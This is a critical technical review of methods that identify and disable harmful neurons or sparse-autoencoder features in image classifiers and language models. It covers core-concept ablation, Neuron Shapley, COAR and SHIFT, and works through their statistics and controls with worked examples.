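Guan and colleagues had some reason to expect a link between core concepts and correct answers. The neurons' concepts covered 49.6% of the identifier core concepts in images that the network classified correctly, compared with 44.1% in images of the same scene that it got wrong. The gap is small and may come from the photographs themselves. A bedroom photographed without its bed is harder to recognise and also gives the neurons fewer core concepts to match.

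The main experiment ranked the neurons for each scene and disabled the top ones by setting their output to zero. Disabling positive neurons lowered accuracy on ADE20k, and disabling more of them tended to lower it further. Disabling the 20 most negative neurons raised accuracy. Identifier core concepts worked better than scoping core concepts for finding both positive and negative neurons.

They report an improvement of "about 1.3%" for ResNet-18 but do not say whether this is in percentage points or relative. Elsewhere they give the network's accuracy on ADE20k as 52.96%. A gain of 1.3 points would bring it to 54.26%, while a relative gain of 1.3% would bring it to 53.65%, a rise of only 0.69 points. Their usage elsewhere does not show which they mean, because they describe another improvement first as a margin of 14.15 and then as 26.7%.

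On Opensurfaces, disabling positive neurons did less damage and disabling negative ones brought a smaller gain. Guan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the annotations, which mostly describe surfaces, so concepts such as "painted" and "wood" become core concepts of living rooms, family rooms, offices and staircases. If scenes share most of their core concepts, sorting by those concepts will select much the same neurons for every scene, and disabling them can do little to help the model tell scenes apart.

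This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the method's results depend on what the annotators chose to mark, which anyone who wants to use it elsewhere should consider. But the explanation has not been tested separately from other differences between the collections. For example, ResNet-18 classifies only 29.26% of the Opensurfaces images correctly, against 52.96% on ADE20k. The method corrected fewer errors on Opensurfaces even though there were more to correct.

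Disabling negative neurons changed accuracy less than disabling positive ones on both collections. Guan and colleagues find this reasonable, since the network's weights stay fixed and removing a few neurons can hardly repair a wrong answer. A simpler reason is that a random disturbance tends to break a correct answer more easily than it corrects a wrong one. The right scene must overtake all the others to correct a mistake, while any one of them overtaking it is enough to cause one.

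### Retraining and the 26.7% figure

Because disabling neurons helped so little, Guan and colleagues also tried training the network again with the core concepts as extra targets. They added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\sum \log \mathcal{P}(c^*|\theta)$$

In this formula, $c^*$ is a core concept present in the image and $\theta$ are the network's weights. The term shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability to that concept. If a bedroom photograph shows a bed, an armchair and a fridge, training now rewards the network for recognising the bed and the armchair as well as the scene.

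ResNet-18 improved by 3.27%, though Guan and colleagues again don't say whether this is in percentage points or a relative change. If both figures are the same kind, retraining gained about two and a half times as much as disabling negative neurons. ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet also improved when trained with identifier core concepts.

Retraining can change every weight in the network, so its success is not evidence that the negative neurons were harmful. It also gives the network new information about which objects are in each training image. The comparison covers training with no core concepts, with scoping concepts and with identifier concepts. Another run with the same number of randomly chosen annotated concepts would show whether the gain came from the core concepts or whether any extra labels would have produced it.

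In the abstract, Guan and colleagues give a much larger figure, writing that core concepts can improve the original model's performance by over 26%. That gain comes from a separate classifier, not from disabling neurons, though a reader could easily think otherwise because the claim follows the description of model manipulation.

This classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that learns boundaries between classes from a list of numbers describing each example. Some of these numbers compare the concepts that the neurons matched in an image with each scene's core concepts. One is the share of the scene's core concepts that the neurons matched. Another is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in either set. A third is the number of matched concepts outside the core set divided by the size of the core set. The SVM also receives a ranking of the scenes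 that combines these scores, and the hidden states of ResNet-18, which are the activations the original network computed for the image.

| Classifier | ADE20k | Opensurfaces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.96% | 29.26% |
| SVM with scoping core concepts | 66.54% | 31.62% |
| SVM with identifier core concepts | 67.11% | 32.27% |

The 14.15-point gain on ADE20k is a relative gain of 26.7% (14.15 / 52.96). The relative gain on Opensurfaces, calculated the same way, is about 10%. Neither result involved disabling neurons.

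The comparison with ResNet-18 is also uneven. Guan and colleagues use the outlines that people drew around the objects in an image to calculate which concepts a neuron matched there, so a concept can only be matched if an annotator marked it. The SVM therefore has indirect access to a human description of the picture, while ResNet-18 has only the pixels. The method as they define it could not produce the scores for a new photograph without annotations. They also report no SVM trained on the hidden states alone, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from the core concepts.

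The published results show a weakness in the scores. Guan and colleagues examined images that the network got wrong, and asked whether the neurons' concepts fitted the wrongly predicted scene better than the true one. With scoping core concepts and the MinMax threshold, the share of core concepts matched was higher for the wrong scene in 78.0% of cases. The score for concepts outside the core set was also higher for the wrong scene in 87.4% of cases, if they computed it using the inequality as printed. Both scores must therefore have been higher for the wrong scene in at least 65.4% of cases. For any one scene, the two scores add up to the total number of matched concepts divided by the number of core concepts, so if both are higher for the wrong scene, that scene must have fewer core concepts. In roughly two thirds of the mistakes or more, some of the apparent fit may therefore come from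 dividing by a smaller number.

### How the improvement may have been counted

The main result of the disabling experiment may come from how the images were selected for each test. Guan and colleagues write that for true predictions they disabled positive neurons and checked whether the network still gave the correct scene. For false predictions, they disabled negative neurons and checked whether it did better. They do not explain how they calculated the accuracies in their plots from these checks. If each accuracy combines the re-tested images with the unchanged answers on the rest, disabling neurons only on correctly classified images can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, and disabling them only on wrongly classified images can only raise it or leave it unchanged. This would be true whichever concepts were used to sort the neurons.

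Take 1,000 images, of which the network classifies 530 correctly. Someone picks 20 neurons at random, and removing them corrects 13 of the wrong answers and breaks 13 of the right ones. The removal has no effect on overall accuracy, but the reported result depends on where it is applied:

| Images on which the neurons are disabled | Corrected | Broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 13 | 13 | 53.0% |
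| Only the 470 wrong ones | 13 | not counted | 54.3% |
| Only the 530 right ones | not counted | 13 | 51.7% |

The same 20 neurons would appear harmful in the second row and helpful in the third. Sorting them by concept beforehand would only add names. A reader who saw only the last two rows would find the pattern Guan and colleagues report, a rise after disabling one set of neurons and a fall after disabling another.

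Removing their negative neurons might still have corrected many answers and broken few, and the 1.3% might then be close to the effect on all images. But we cannot distinguish that case from the invented one by measuring improvement only on errors.

Another difficulty is that the method needs the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove, because the lists of negative neurons differ between scenes. In one of the paper's examples, the network classifies a bedroom as a utility room. Someone must already know that the picture shows a bedroom to disable the neurons that are negative for bedrooms. Using the network's own answer would select the neurons that are negative for utility rooms. These could well include the bed neuron, and removing it would make the mistake harder to correct.

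Using the correct label to choose which neurons to disable can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to concepts. In ResNet-18's last layer, removing any active neuron with a negative weight for "bedroom" raises the bedroom score. Doing this for every bedroom photograph, and the equivalent for every kitchen, would leak information about the correct label into the network's predictions. Guan and colleagues choose neurons by concept rather than by weight, which leaks less information, but their choice still depends on the label that the network is supposed to predict.

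Guan and colleagues also do not compare their results with the effect of disabling random neurons. Their plots show only the original accuracy and the accuracy after disabling positive or negative neurons for each kind of core concept. Earlier experiments on scene classifiers suggest that disabling positive neurons would lower accuracy more than disabling random ones, because removing random sets of neurons from AlexNet made almost no difference to the classes tested. The claim that positive neurons matter is therefore reasonably safe. The reported gain from disabling negative neurons is so small that disabling random neurons could match it.

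### What a fair test would need

A fair test would disable the chosen neurons on every test image, including those the network had classified correctly, and report how many answers this corrected and how many it broke. Both counts matter because the same net gain can be weak or strong evidence. If disabling the neurons corrected 40 of 1,000 answers and broke 27, the net gain would be 1.3 percentage points. But if each of the 67 changed answers were equally likely to be corrected or broken, the difference would typically vary by about $\sqrt{67}$, or 8, so a gain of 13 would be weak evidence. Correcting 14 answers and breaking 1 would give the same net gain, but that split would rarely happen by chance.

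The test should not use the correct scene to choose which neurons to disable for an image. One option is to disable the same neurons for every image, such as those that are negative for the most scenes. Another is to take the network's five most probable scenes, run the image once with each scene's negative neurons disabled, and keep the answer with the highest probability. This second procedure could be used on a photograph whose scene is unknown, but it could fail because disabling neurons may raise the probability of a wrong scene as easily as that of the right one.

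A researcher who only wants to study bedrooms can disable the bedroom's negative neurons throughout and report both class accuracy and overall accuracy. Both are needed because the network may start to answer "bedroom" more often, which can raise class accuracy even if the network is no better at recognising bedrooms.

Images used to choose the neurons should not also be used to measure the effect. Guan and colleagues calculate the contribution score from correctly classified images and also test the removal of positive neurons on correctly classified images, but they do not describe splitting the images between the two purposes. The number of neurons to remove and the kind of core concept should also be chosen before the final measurement, because reporting the best of several settings will show some improvement by chance even if none of them really helps.

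The control should match each strongly negative neuron with a randomly drawn one that has a similar average activation on the same scene. Strongly negative neurons are active, whereas 20 neurons drawn without matching would include many that hardly respond to bedrooms and whose removal changes little. The draw should be repeated many times to show how much the result varies.

Two further controls would test whether the choice of concepts matters. The first sorts the neurons for bedrooms using the core concepts of kitchens. If removing the resulting negative neurons helps just as much, the gain does not depend on the bedroom's concepts. The second replaces the core concepts with the scene's ten most common annotated concepts. Guan and colleagues used such a list as a baseline when they tested their explanations of the network's answers, but the disabling plots do not include it, so readers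 cannot tell what ConceptNet added to the sorting.

Accuracy alone would also miss most of the effect of disabling a neuron, because it changes only when the top answer changes. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* sets one neuron at a time to zero and records the change in cross-entropy loss as well as accuracy. For a single image, cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If disabling a neuron lowers the probability of "bedroom" from 82% to 57%, the answer stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.56. A measure that registers such shifts would need fewer images to detect an effect as small as the one at issue here.

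Researchers should also repeat the test with mean ablation, since Guan and colleagues used only zero ablation. Anyone repeating the experiment should first check the code, at the repository address given in the paper, to find out which images the plotted accuracies cover. If they cover every image, the objection about counting no longer applies, and the main remaining problem is the lack of matched controls.

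## The case for choosing neurons by measured effect

A researcher who sorts neurons by concept still has to disable them to find out whether they help or harm the model. Ghorbani and Zou start by estimating how much each neuron adds to or takes away from a model's performance, and use only those estimates to choose which neurons to remove. Their method, Neuron Shapley, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members.

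### The trouble with disabling one neuron at a time

The simplest measurement is leave-one-out: disable one neuron and record how far performance falls. If $N$ is the set of all neurons and $V(S)$ is the model's performance when only the neurons in $S$ are working, neuron $i$ has a leave-one-out score of $V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$. Performance can be accuracy or any other number calculated from the model's answers.

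As Leavitt and Morcos objected, such a test can miss neurons that do the same job. Suppose an invented network has a helpful neuron, A, and two harmful ones, B and C, which do the same damage whether one or both are working:

| Working neurons | Performance |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| A | 75 |
| B, C or both | 45 |
| A with B, C or both | 65 |

The full network scores 65. Disabling A lowers this to 45, so A has a leave-one-out score of 20. Disabling only B or only C changes nothing, because either one is enough to lower performance by 10, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0. Someone who relied on these scores would keep B and C, although disabling them together would raise performance to 75.

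The Shapley value takes account of such overlaps. It is a neuron's average marginal contribution, meaning the change in performance when the neuron joins a subset of the others, over all possible subsets. With $n$ neurons, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The denominator $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ is the number of subsets of the same size as $S$. The formula therefore averages the contributions within each size first, and then averages over the sizes:

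| Other neurons already working | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 − 50 = 25 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| 1 | 20 with B, 20 with C; average 20 | −10 with A, 0 with C; average −5 |
| 2 | 65 − 45 = 20 | 65 − 65 = 0 |
| Shapley value | 21.67 | −3.33 |

C has the same value as B, so both harmful neurons now have a negative score.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula with all four of the following properties. A neuron that never changes performance gets a value of zero. Two neurons that are interchangeable in every subset get the same value. The values of all the neurons add up to a fixed total. Finally, if performance is the sum of two measures, a neuron's value is the sum of its values on each. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that cannot share patients' data, but could each calculate the neurons' values on their own patients and add up the results.

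The neurons' values add up to $V(N) - V(\emptyset)$, the full network's performance minus that of a network with every neuron disabled. In the example, this is 65 − 50 = 15. Ghorbani and Zou give the total as $V(N)$ alone, as do Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*. This is correct only if the disabled network scores zero, an assumption that *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) states explicitly. A classifier with two possible answers will usually be right about half the time even when it is only guessing.

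Removing a neuron with a negative value does not always help. Removing B alone gains nothing, and removing some neurons with negative values even lowers performance. Suppose another network has two neurons, D and E, and scores 50 with neither, 30 with only D, 50 with only E, and 60 with both. Adding D changes the score by −20 without E and by +10 with E, so D's value is the average, −5. Yet disabling D in the full network lowers the score from 60 to 50. Researchers still have to test the removal itself, as Ghorbani and Zou do.

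### Estimating the values

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters before its final layer. The number of subsets of those filters has more than 5,000 digits. Trying them all is impossible, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by sampling.

A Shapley value is also a neuron's average contribution over all the orders in which the neurons could be added to the network. Ghorbani and Zou therefore disable the full network's neurons one by one in a random order and record how far performance falls at each step. In the network with A, B and C, performance starts at 65. If the order is B, A, C, performance stays at 65 when B is disabled, falls to 45 when A is disabled, and rises to 50 when C is disabled. The contributions in this order are therefore 0 for B, 20 for A and −5 for C. Averaging each neuron's contributions over many random orders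 estimates its Shapley value.

Two shortcuts make this practical. The first is early truncation. Disabling about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to ruin its accuracy, and measuring further removals after that would waste time. Ghorbani and Zou therefore stop the run once accuracy falls below 20% (10% in another passage of the paper) and give the remaining filters a contribution of zero. This reduces the work about tenfold.

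Truncation also changes what the values mean. A filter gets a nonzero contribution only in runs where it is removed before the network fails, so its value mostly reflects what it adds to a nearly complete network. This may be more useful than the full average for someone who wants to remove a few filters, but truncation can understate some effects. If the runs in the three-neuron example stopped once performance fell below 46, the values of B and C would shrink from −3.33 to −1.67, while A's would stay the same.

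The second shortcut comes from bandit problems, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machines to keep playing. Ghorbani and Zou want to identify the 100 most important filters and do not need an exact value for every other one. After each run, they calculate a margin of error for each filter. If $\hat\phi_i$ is the average of $t_i$ measurements and $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is their variance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

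$$|\phi_i - \hat\phi_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2/\delta)\, \hat\sigma_i^2}{t_i}} + \frac{7 \ln(2/\delta)}{3(t_i - 1)}$$

The margin shrinks as measurements accumulate, and it shrinks faster for a filter whose contribution hardly varies. Suppose the 100th-largest estimate is 0.004. A filter whose value lies between 0.010 and 0.014 is clearly in the top 100 and needs no more measurements. One whose value lies between 0.001 and 0.006 is still undecided, so they keep measuring it. They stop when no filter is undecided.

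On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the bandit rule needed 8.7% as many measurements as plain sampling. The two methods ranked the filters almost identically (rank correlation 0.988).

Even with both shortcuts, the Inception-v3 calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. The computing time depends heavily on the model. Vahedifar and colleagues used the same kind of sampling on ResNet-18 to decide which filters to protect while the network learned new tasks. Training on ImageNet took 47 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 38 hours for the closest competing method among those that store no old data. They still name the estimation as their method's main practical limitation, because the computation it requires grows with the size of the network.

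### Thirty filters out of 17,216

Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, then removed filters from Inception-v3 and measured its accuracy on 25,000 other photographs. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Without the top 30, the model was no better than guessing.

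A second SqueezeNet, trained with dropout, could lose almost half of its filters, lowest-value first, without much harm, but removing the 30 highest-value filters still ruined it. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in GPT-2, where masking selected groups that made up less than 2% of the neurons did far more damage than masking 15% at random.

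Many of Inception-v3's most valuable filters are in its early layers. Some respond to white rather than black, or to vertical stripes rather than smooth surfaces. In later layers, valuable filters respond to how colourful or crowded a picture is. These properties help with many classes without defining any of them, so sorting the filters by core concepts, as Guan and colleagues do with their contribution score, could easily class these filters as negative. Measuring effects avoids this mistake. It also requires no concept labels, so it can identify important neurons whose function nobody has named.

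Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter to a single class. They measured performance by accuracy on that class and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 remaining filters sharply lowered accuracy on that class and left overall accuracy intact. They chose the filters using 25 images per class and tested on another 25, so each test image accounts for four percentage points of class accuracy.

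One of the most valuable zebra filters responds to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responds to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone lifting them. Both filters help on these test images. Someone who wanted the model to recognise a dumbbell on an empty floor might prefer it not to rely on arms, but they could not tell from the values which filter to distrust.

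### Repairing a gender classifier

The best-known repair concerns a SqueezeNet that labels faces as male or female. It was 98.0% accurate on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs used to train it, but only 54.7% accurate on Black women in another collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Ghorbani and Zou estimated how much each filter contributed to accuracy on this benchmark and disabled the filters with the most negative contributions. Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9%, and accuracy on all the benchmark's faces rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on CelebA fell slightly.

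According to an appendix, the researchers used half of the benchmark's images to estimate the values for choosing filters and the other half to measure the repair. The gain therefore does not come from fitting the choice of filters to the test faces. However, both halves come from one collection, so the repair might work less well on photographs taken elsewhere.

Another doubt is that accuracy on men may have fallen. Ghorbani and Zou describe the benchmark as having equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If so, the 27.2-point gain for Black women adds 27.2 / 4 = 6.8 points to overall accuracy, which is the entire reported rise. But they also report a substantial gain for white women, so accuracy on men must then have fallen by about as much as accuracy on white women rose.

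We would expect this if disabling the filters made the network answer "female" more often. Lowering the score required for that answer would have a similar effect. Ghorbani and Zou do not test this simpler change, so their result shows that the repaired model was more accurate on the benchmark, but not that removing filters was the best way to improve it.

### Filters that help an attacker

In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou tried to protect Inception-v3 from altered photographs. The attacker changes each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255 to make the network give a randomly chosen wrong answer. They defined performance as the attacker's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs. A filter therefore has a high value if it contributes more to the attacker's success than to that accuracy.

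Disabling the 16 filters with the highest values cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 74% to 67%. However, Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that this "is not an effective defense method against white box attacks", in which the attacker can inspect the network. Such an attacker can design a new attack on the modified network. Disabling the filters did reduce the success rate of attacks designed on other networks, by 37% on average.

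The filters' values for this purpose had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for ordinary accuracy. Anyone who publishes a list of harmful neurons should therefore say how they measured the harm. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) found that some neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits helped it recognise certain digits and hindered it with others.

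It also matters which model's performance is measured. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) uses Shapley values to choose which neurons to disable in a language model, but those values measure each neuron's contribution to a separate classifier trained on the model's activations. A neuron that helps this classifier detect a stereotype may have little effect on whether the language model produces one.

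### Cheaper ways to measure the effect

Leave-one-out needs only one test per neuron, and researchers still use it. *NEAT* (2025) describes a version for language models that sets one neuron at a time to zero and adds up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of words related to a concept. The total therefore shows how much a neuron matters to the concept, but not whether it promotes or suppresses those words.

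Neuron conductance, a method from 2018, uses gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes. It follows the network's response as the input changes from a blank image to the actual photograph, and counts the part of that response that passes through each neuron. Ghorbani and Zou compared it with Neuron Shapley:

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to guessing | 30 | about 60 |
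| Carousel accuracy without the top 10 / top 20 filters | 20% / 8% | 64% / 40% |
| Gender classifier's accuracy after repair | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs after the attack repair | 67% | 53.2% |

The carousel test is the fairest of these, because both methods used the same number of images. In the first test, conductance used 100 images and Neuron Shapley drew from 25,000. Both methods are also scored by the effect of removing filters, which Neuron Shapley measures directly. Conductance was only slightly faster, taking 19 hours to Neuron Shapley's 21.

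Other gradient methods are much faster. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, estimate the effect of disabling a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output, which gives scores for the whole network in a single pass. To approximate the Shapley value more closely, they use integrated gradients, calculated in 50 steps. Cao and colleagues ranked neurons by the same score. This version uses only coalitions of neurons from the same layer, so it can miss a neuron that duplicates one in another layer.

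Khakzar and colleagues also show that a network with many neurons disabled can work quite differently from the original. They designed a pruning procedure to cause this and used it to cut VGG-16 to a tenth of its neurons for each photograph. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the full network and became active only because others were disabled. A neuron's contribution to such a small subnetwork may be a poor guide to its role in the full network, which is another reason to favour truncation.

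*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) describes an alternative called COAR. It disables many random sets of components, then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were disabled. Each component's coefficient estimates the size and sign of its effect. For the invented network with neurons A, B and C, a regression on all eight subsets would give coefficients of 21.25, −3.75 and −3.75, close to the Shapley values. Both methods would identify the two harmful neurons that leave-one-out misses.

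### Measured effects in language models

Mixtral is a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight blocks of neurons called experts. Dixit and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate each expert's contribution to arithmetic. The calculation took almost nine days on one graphics processor, even with only 256 experts. They then removed experts and tested the model on school maths word problems. Removing the expert with the lowest value raised accuracy slightly above the original 65%, but removing the five with the lowest values lowered it by 4% on average. Some experts with low values were evidently still useful, at least on this related task.

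In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) use integrated gradients to estimate whether each individual neuron raises or lowers the probability of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, they ask each question three times, with the options in a different order each time. They choose the neurons using five questions per task and test them on 100 other questions.

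Setting the "bad" neurons to zero raised accuracy by a relative 10.8% in LLaMA 2-7B, 19.3% in Baichuan 2-7B and 3.7% in LLaMA 2-13B, averaged over four tasks. Intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by less than 1%. This is direct evidence that some neurons in these 2023 models lower accuracy on a task and that measuring neurons' effects can identify them. However, Li and colleagues found that some neurons helped with one task and harmed another.

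They also report larger gains from both zeroing bad neurons and doubling the activations of good ones, and take this as evidence that the two groups interact. But they tried several mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best result. The mixtures appear to include only good neurons and only bad ones, in which case the combined method could not have done worse than either alone.

Removing the neurons that contribute most to a model's answer can improve its accuracy. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) look for the neurons that most raise the score of the model's preferred answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They zero the top 5% to 40% of these neurons in one layer at a time, then choose the layer and percentage that give the best accuracy on ten questions. On separate test questions, accuracy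 rose by 0.6 to 10.3 percentage points on all six tasks in three newer models, whereas removing random neurons made almost no difference.

Ten questions are very few for choosing a layer and percentage. LLaMA 3.1-8B has 32 layers, which gives 256 combinations of layer and percentage, but accuracy on ten questions can take only eleven values. Many combinations must have tied, and another ten questions might well have led to a different layer. The gains on the test questions are still evidence that removing these neurons helped.

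Ali and colleagues believe that the neurons they removed carried shortcuts that do not work on the new task. The higher accuracy is consistent with this, but it does not show what the shortcuts are. As Dixit and colleagues say of their own method, measuring a unit's contribution does not explain how the unit makes it. This limitation matters more because a neuron can do more than one thing. A neuron that responds to both a useful cue and a misleading one gets a single value for each measure of performance, and disabling it removes both responses.

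## The case for removing finer units than neurons

Marks and colleagues try to avoid removing a neuron's useful responses along with its misleading ones. They ablate sparse autoencoder features, which tend to respond to one concept each. A person decides which features the model should not use.

### How one neuron comes to carry several concepts

Superposition is when a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a concept as a direction in that space. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but they can represent three concepts if the directions don't all have to be perpendicular.

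Suppose an invented layer has two neurons and represents beds, water and cars by three directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

| Concept in the photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Values after disabling neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Water | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, 0 |

Later layers can detect a concept by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of the concept's direction and adding the results. On a photograph of water, this gives 1 for water and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. After neuron 2 is disabled, photographs of water and of cars produce the same values, and the scores for water and cars are both 0.25 on either photograph. The network can still recognise beds, but it can no longer tell water from cars. Disabling neuron 1 instead would erase beds and weaken the other two concepts, so disabling a single neuron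 cannot remove water alone.

The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts occur together. But if a photograph shows both water and a car, the values add up to −1 and 0, and each concept scores 0.5 instead of 1.

Superposition may not be the only reason neurons respond to several concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes evidence that random starting weights can make a neuron polysemantic, even in a network with more neurons than concepts. The paper also measured sharing in a GPT-2 model that judges film reviews. The 30% of neurons most active for positive reviews and the 30% most active for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, while random sets of this size would overlap by about 30%. However, some of the shared neurons may be very active on all text rather than encode both concepts.

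### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations in one layer, the autoencoder computes

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is on this input. The constant $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every input, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Training minimises the size of this error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features:

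$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction without the error term. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input, which tends to produce features that people can interpret, without anyone specifying the concepts in advance.

To remove a set $S$ of features, one subtracts their contributions and leaves the rest of the layer alone:

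$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

In the invented layer above, an autoencoder with one feature each for beds, water and cars would represent a photograph of a car using only the car feature. The water feature would be zero, so removing it would change nothing. On a photograph of water, removing the water feature would take away the whole signal, which is spread over both neurons.

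Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, using 64 features for each neuron. Each autoencoder took about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train, which is a lot for such a small model, although the training only has to be done once. The autoencoders still failed to reconstruct 1–15% of the variance in the activations. If part of a concept lies in that error, it stays in the model after every feature for the concept is removed.

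Marks and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable neurons and features were, from 0 to 100. Among randomly chosen units, neurons averaged 32.6 and features 52.8. Among the units that most influenced a classifier described below, neurons averaged 36.0 and features 81.5. The raters came from an online community interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this choice certainly affected the results.

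Features also explained the model's behaviour more compactly. On tests of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because a single error term can contain a lot of information.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

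Marks and colleagues designed their removal method, SHIFT, for cases where a misleading cue predicts the right answer perfectly in all the available training data. This can happen when the examples of each class come from a different source, so a classifier can learn to recognise the source instead of the class. Most methods for removing such a cue need some labelled examples in which the cue and the right answer disagree, but SHIFT instead needs a person who can recognise which features are irrelevant to the task.

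They tested it on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could score perfectly on it by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The linear classifier computed a weighted sum of activations from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, averaged over the text.

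SHIFT first estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's answers on the training biographies. The measure is how far the negative log-probability of the correct profession would change if the feature were set to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m(x \mid \text{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

Here $m$ is the negative log-probability and $a$ is the feature's activity on biography $x$. Testing tens of thousands of features one by one would be slow, so the researchers approximated this effect with integrated gradients, the method Cao and colleagues used to rank neurons. They found 67 features with a substantial effect.

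For each of the 67 features, the researchers then looked at ordinary text that strongly activated it and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In total, they judged 55 features irrelevant to the task and set them to zero.

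In the results below, gender accuracy is the share of answers that would be correct if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman". A classifier that ignored gender would score 50%. The fourth column gives worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
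|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. A right answer about a male professor or a female nurse counts as correct for both profession and gender. For a female professor or a male nurse, every answer is correct for exactly one of the two. If $u$ is the profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $r$ is the profession accuracy on the other two groups, then overall profession accuracy is $(u + r)/2$ and overall gender accuracy is $(u + 100 - r)/2$. Adding these equations gives $u$, and subtracting them gives $r$.

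The original classifier was therefore almost always right when a biography fitted the pattern in its training data, and wrong three times out of four when it did not. SHIFT lowered its accuracy by about 7 points on biographies that fitted the pattern and raised it by 60 on the others. Retraining only the final classifier on the same biased biographies, with the 55 features still off, recovered part of the lost accuracy. The retrained classifier did not go back to relying on gender, and its profession accuracy matched that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

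### Whether neurons would have done as well

Marks and colleagues planned to run the same procedure with neurons but abandoned the plan because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. One influential neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and also to tokens in any sentence with capital letters or numbers. A person looking at this neuron could not tell whether it had more to do with gender or with profession.

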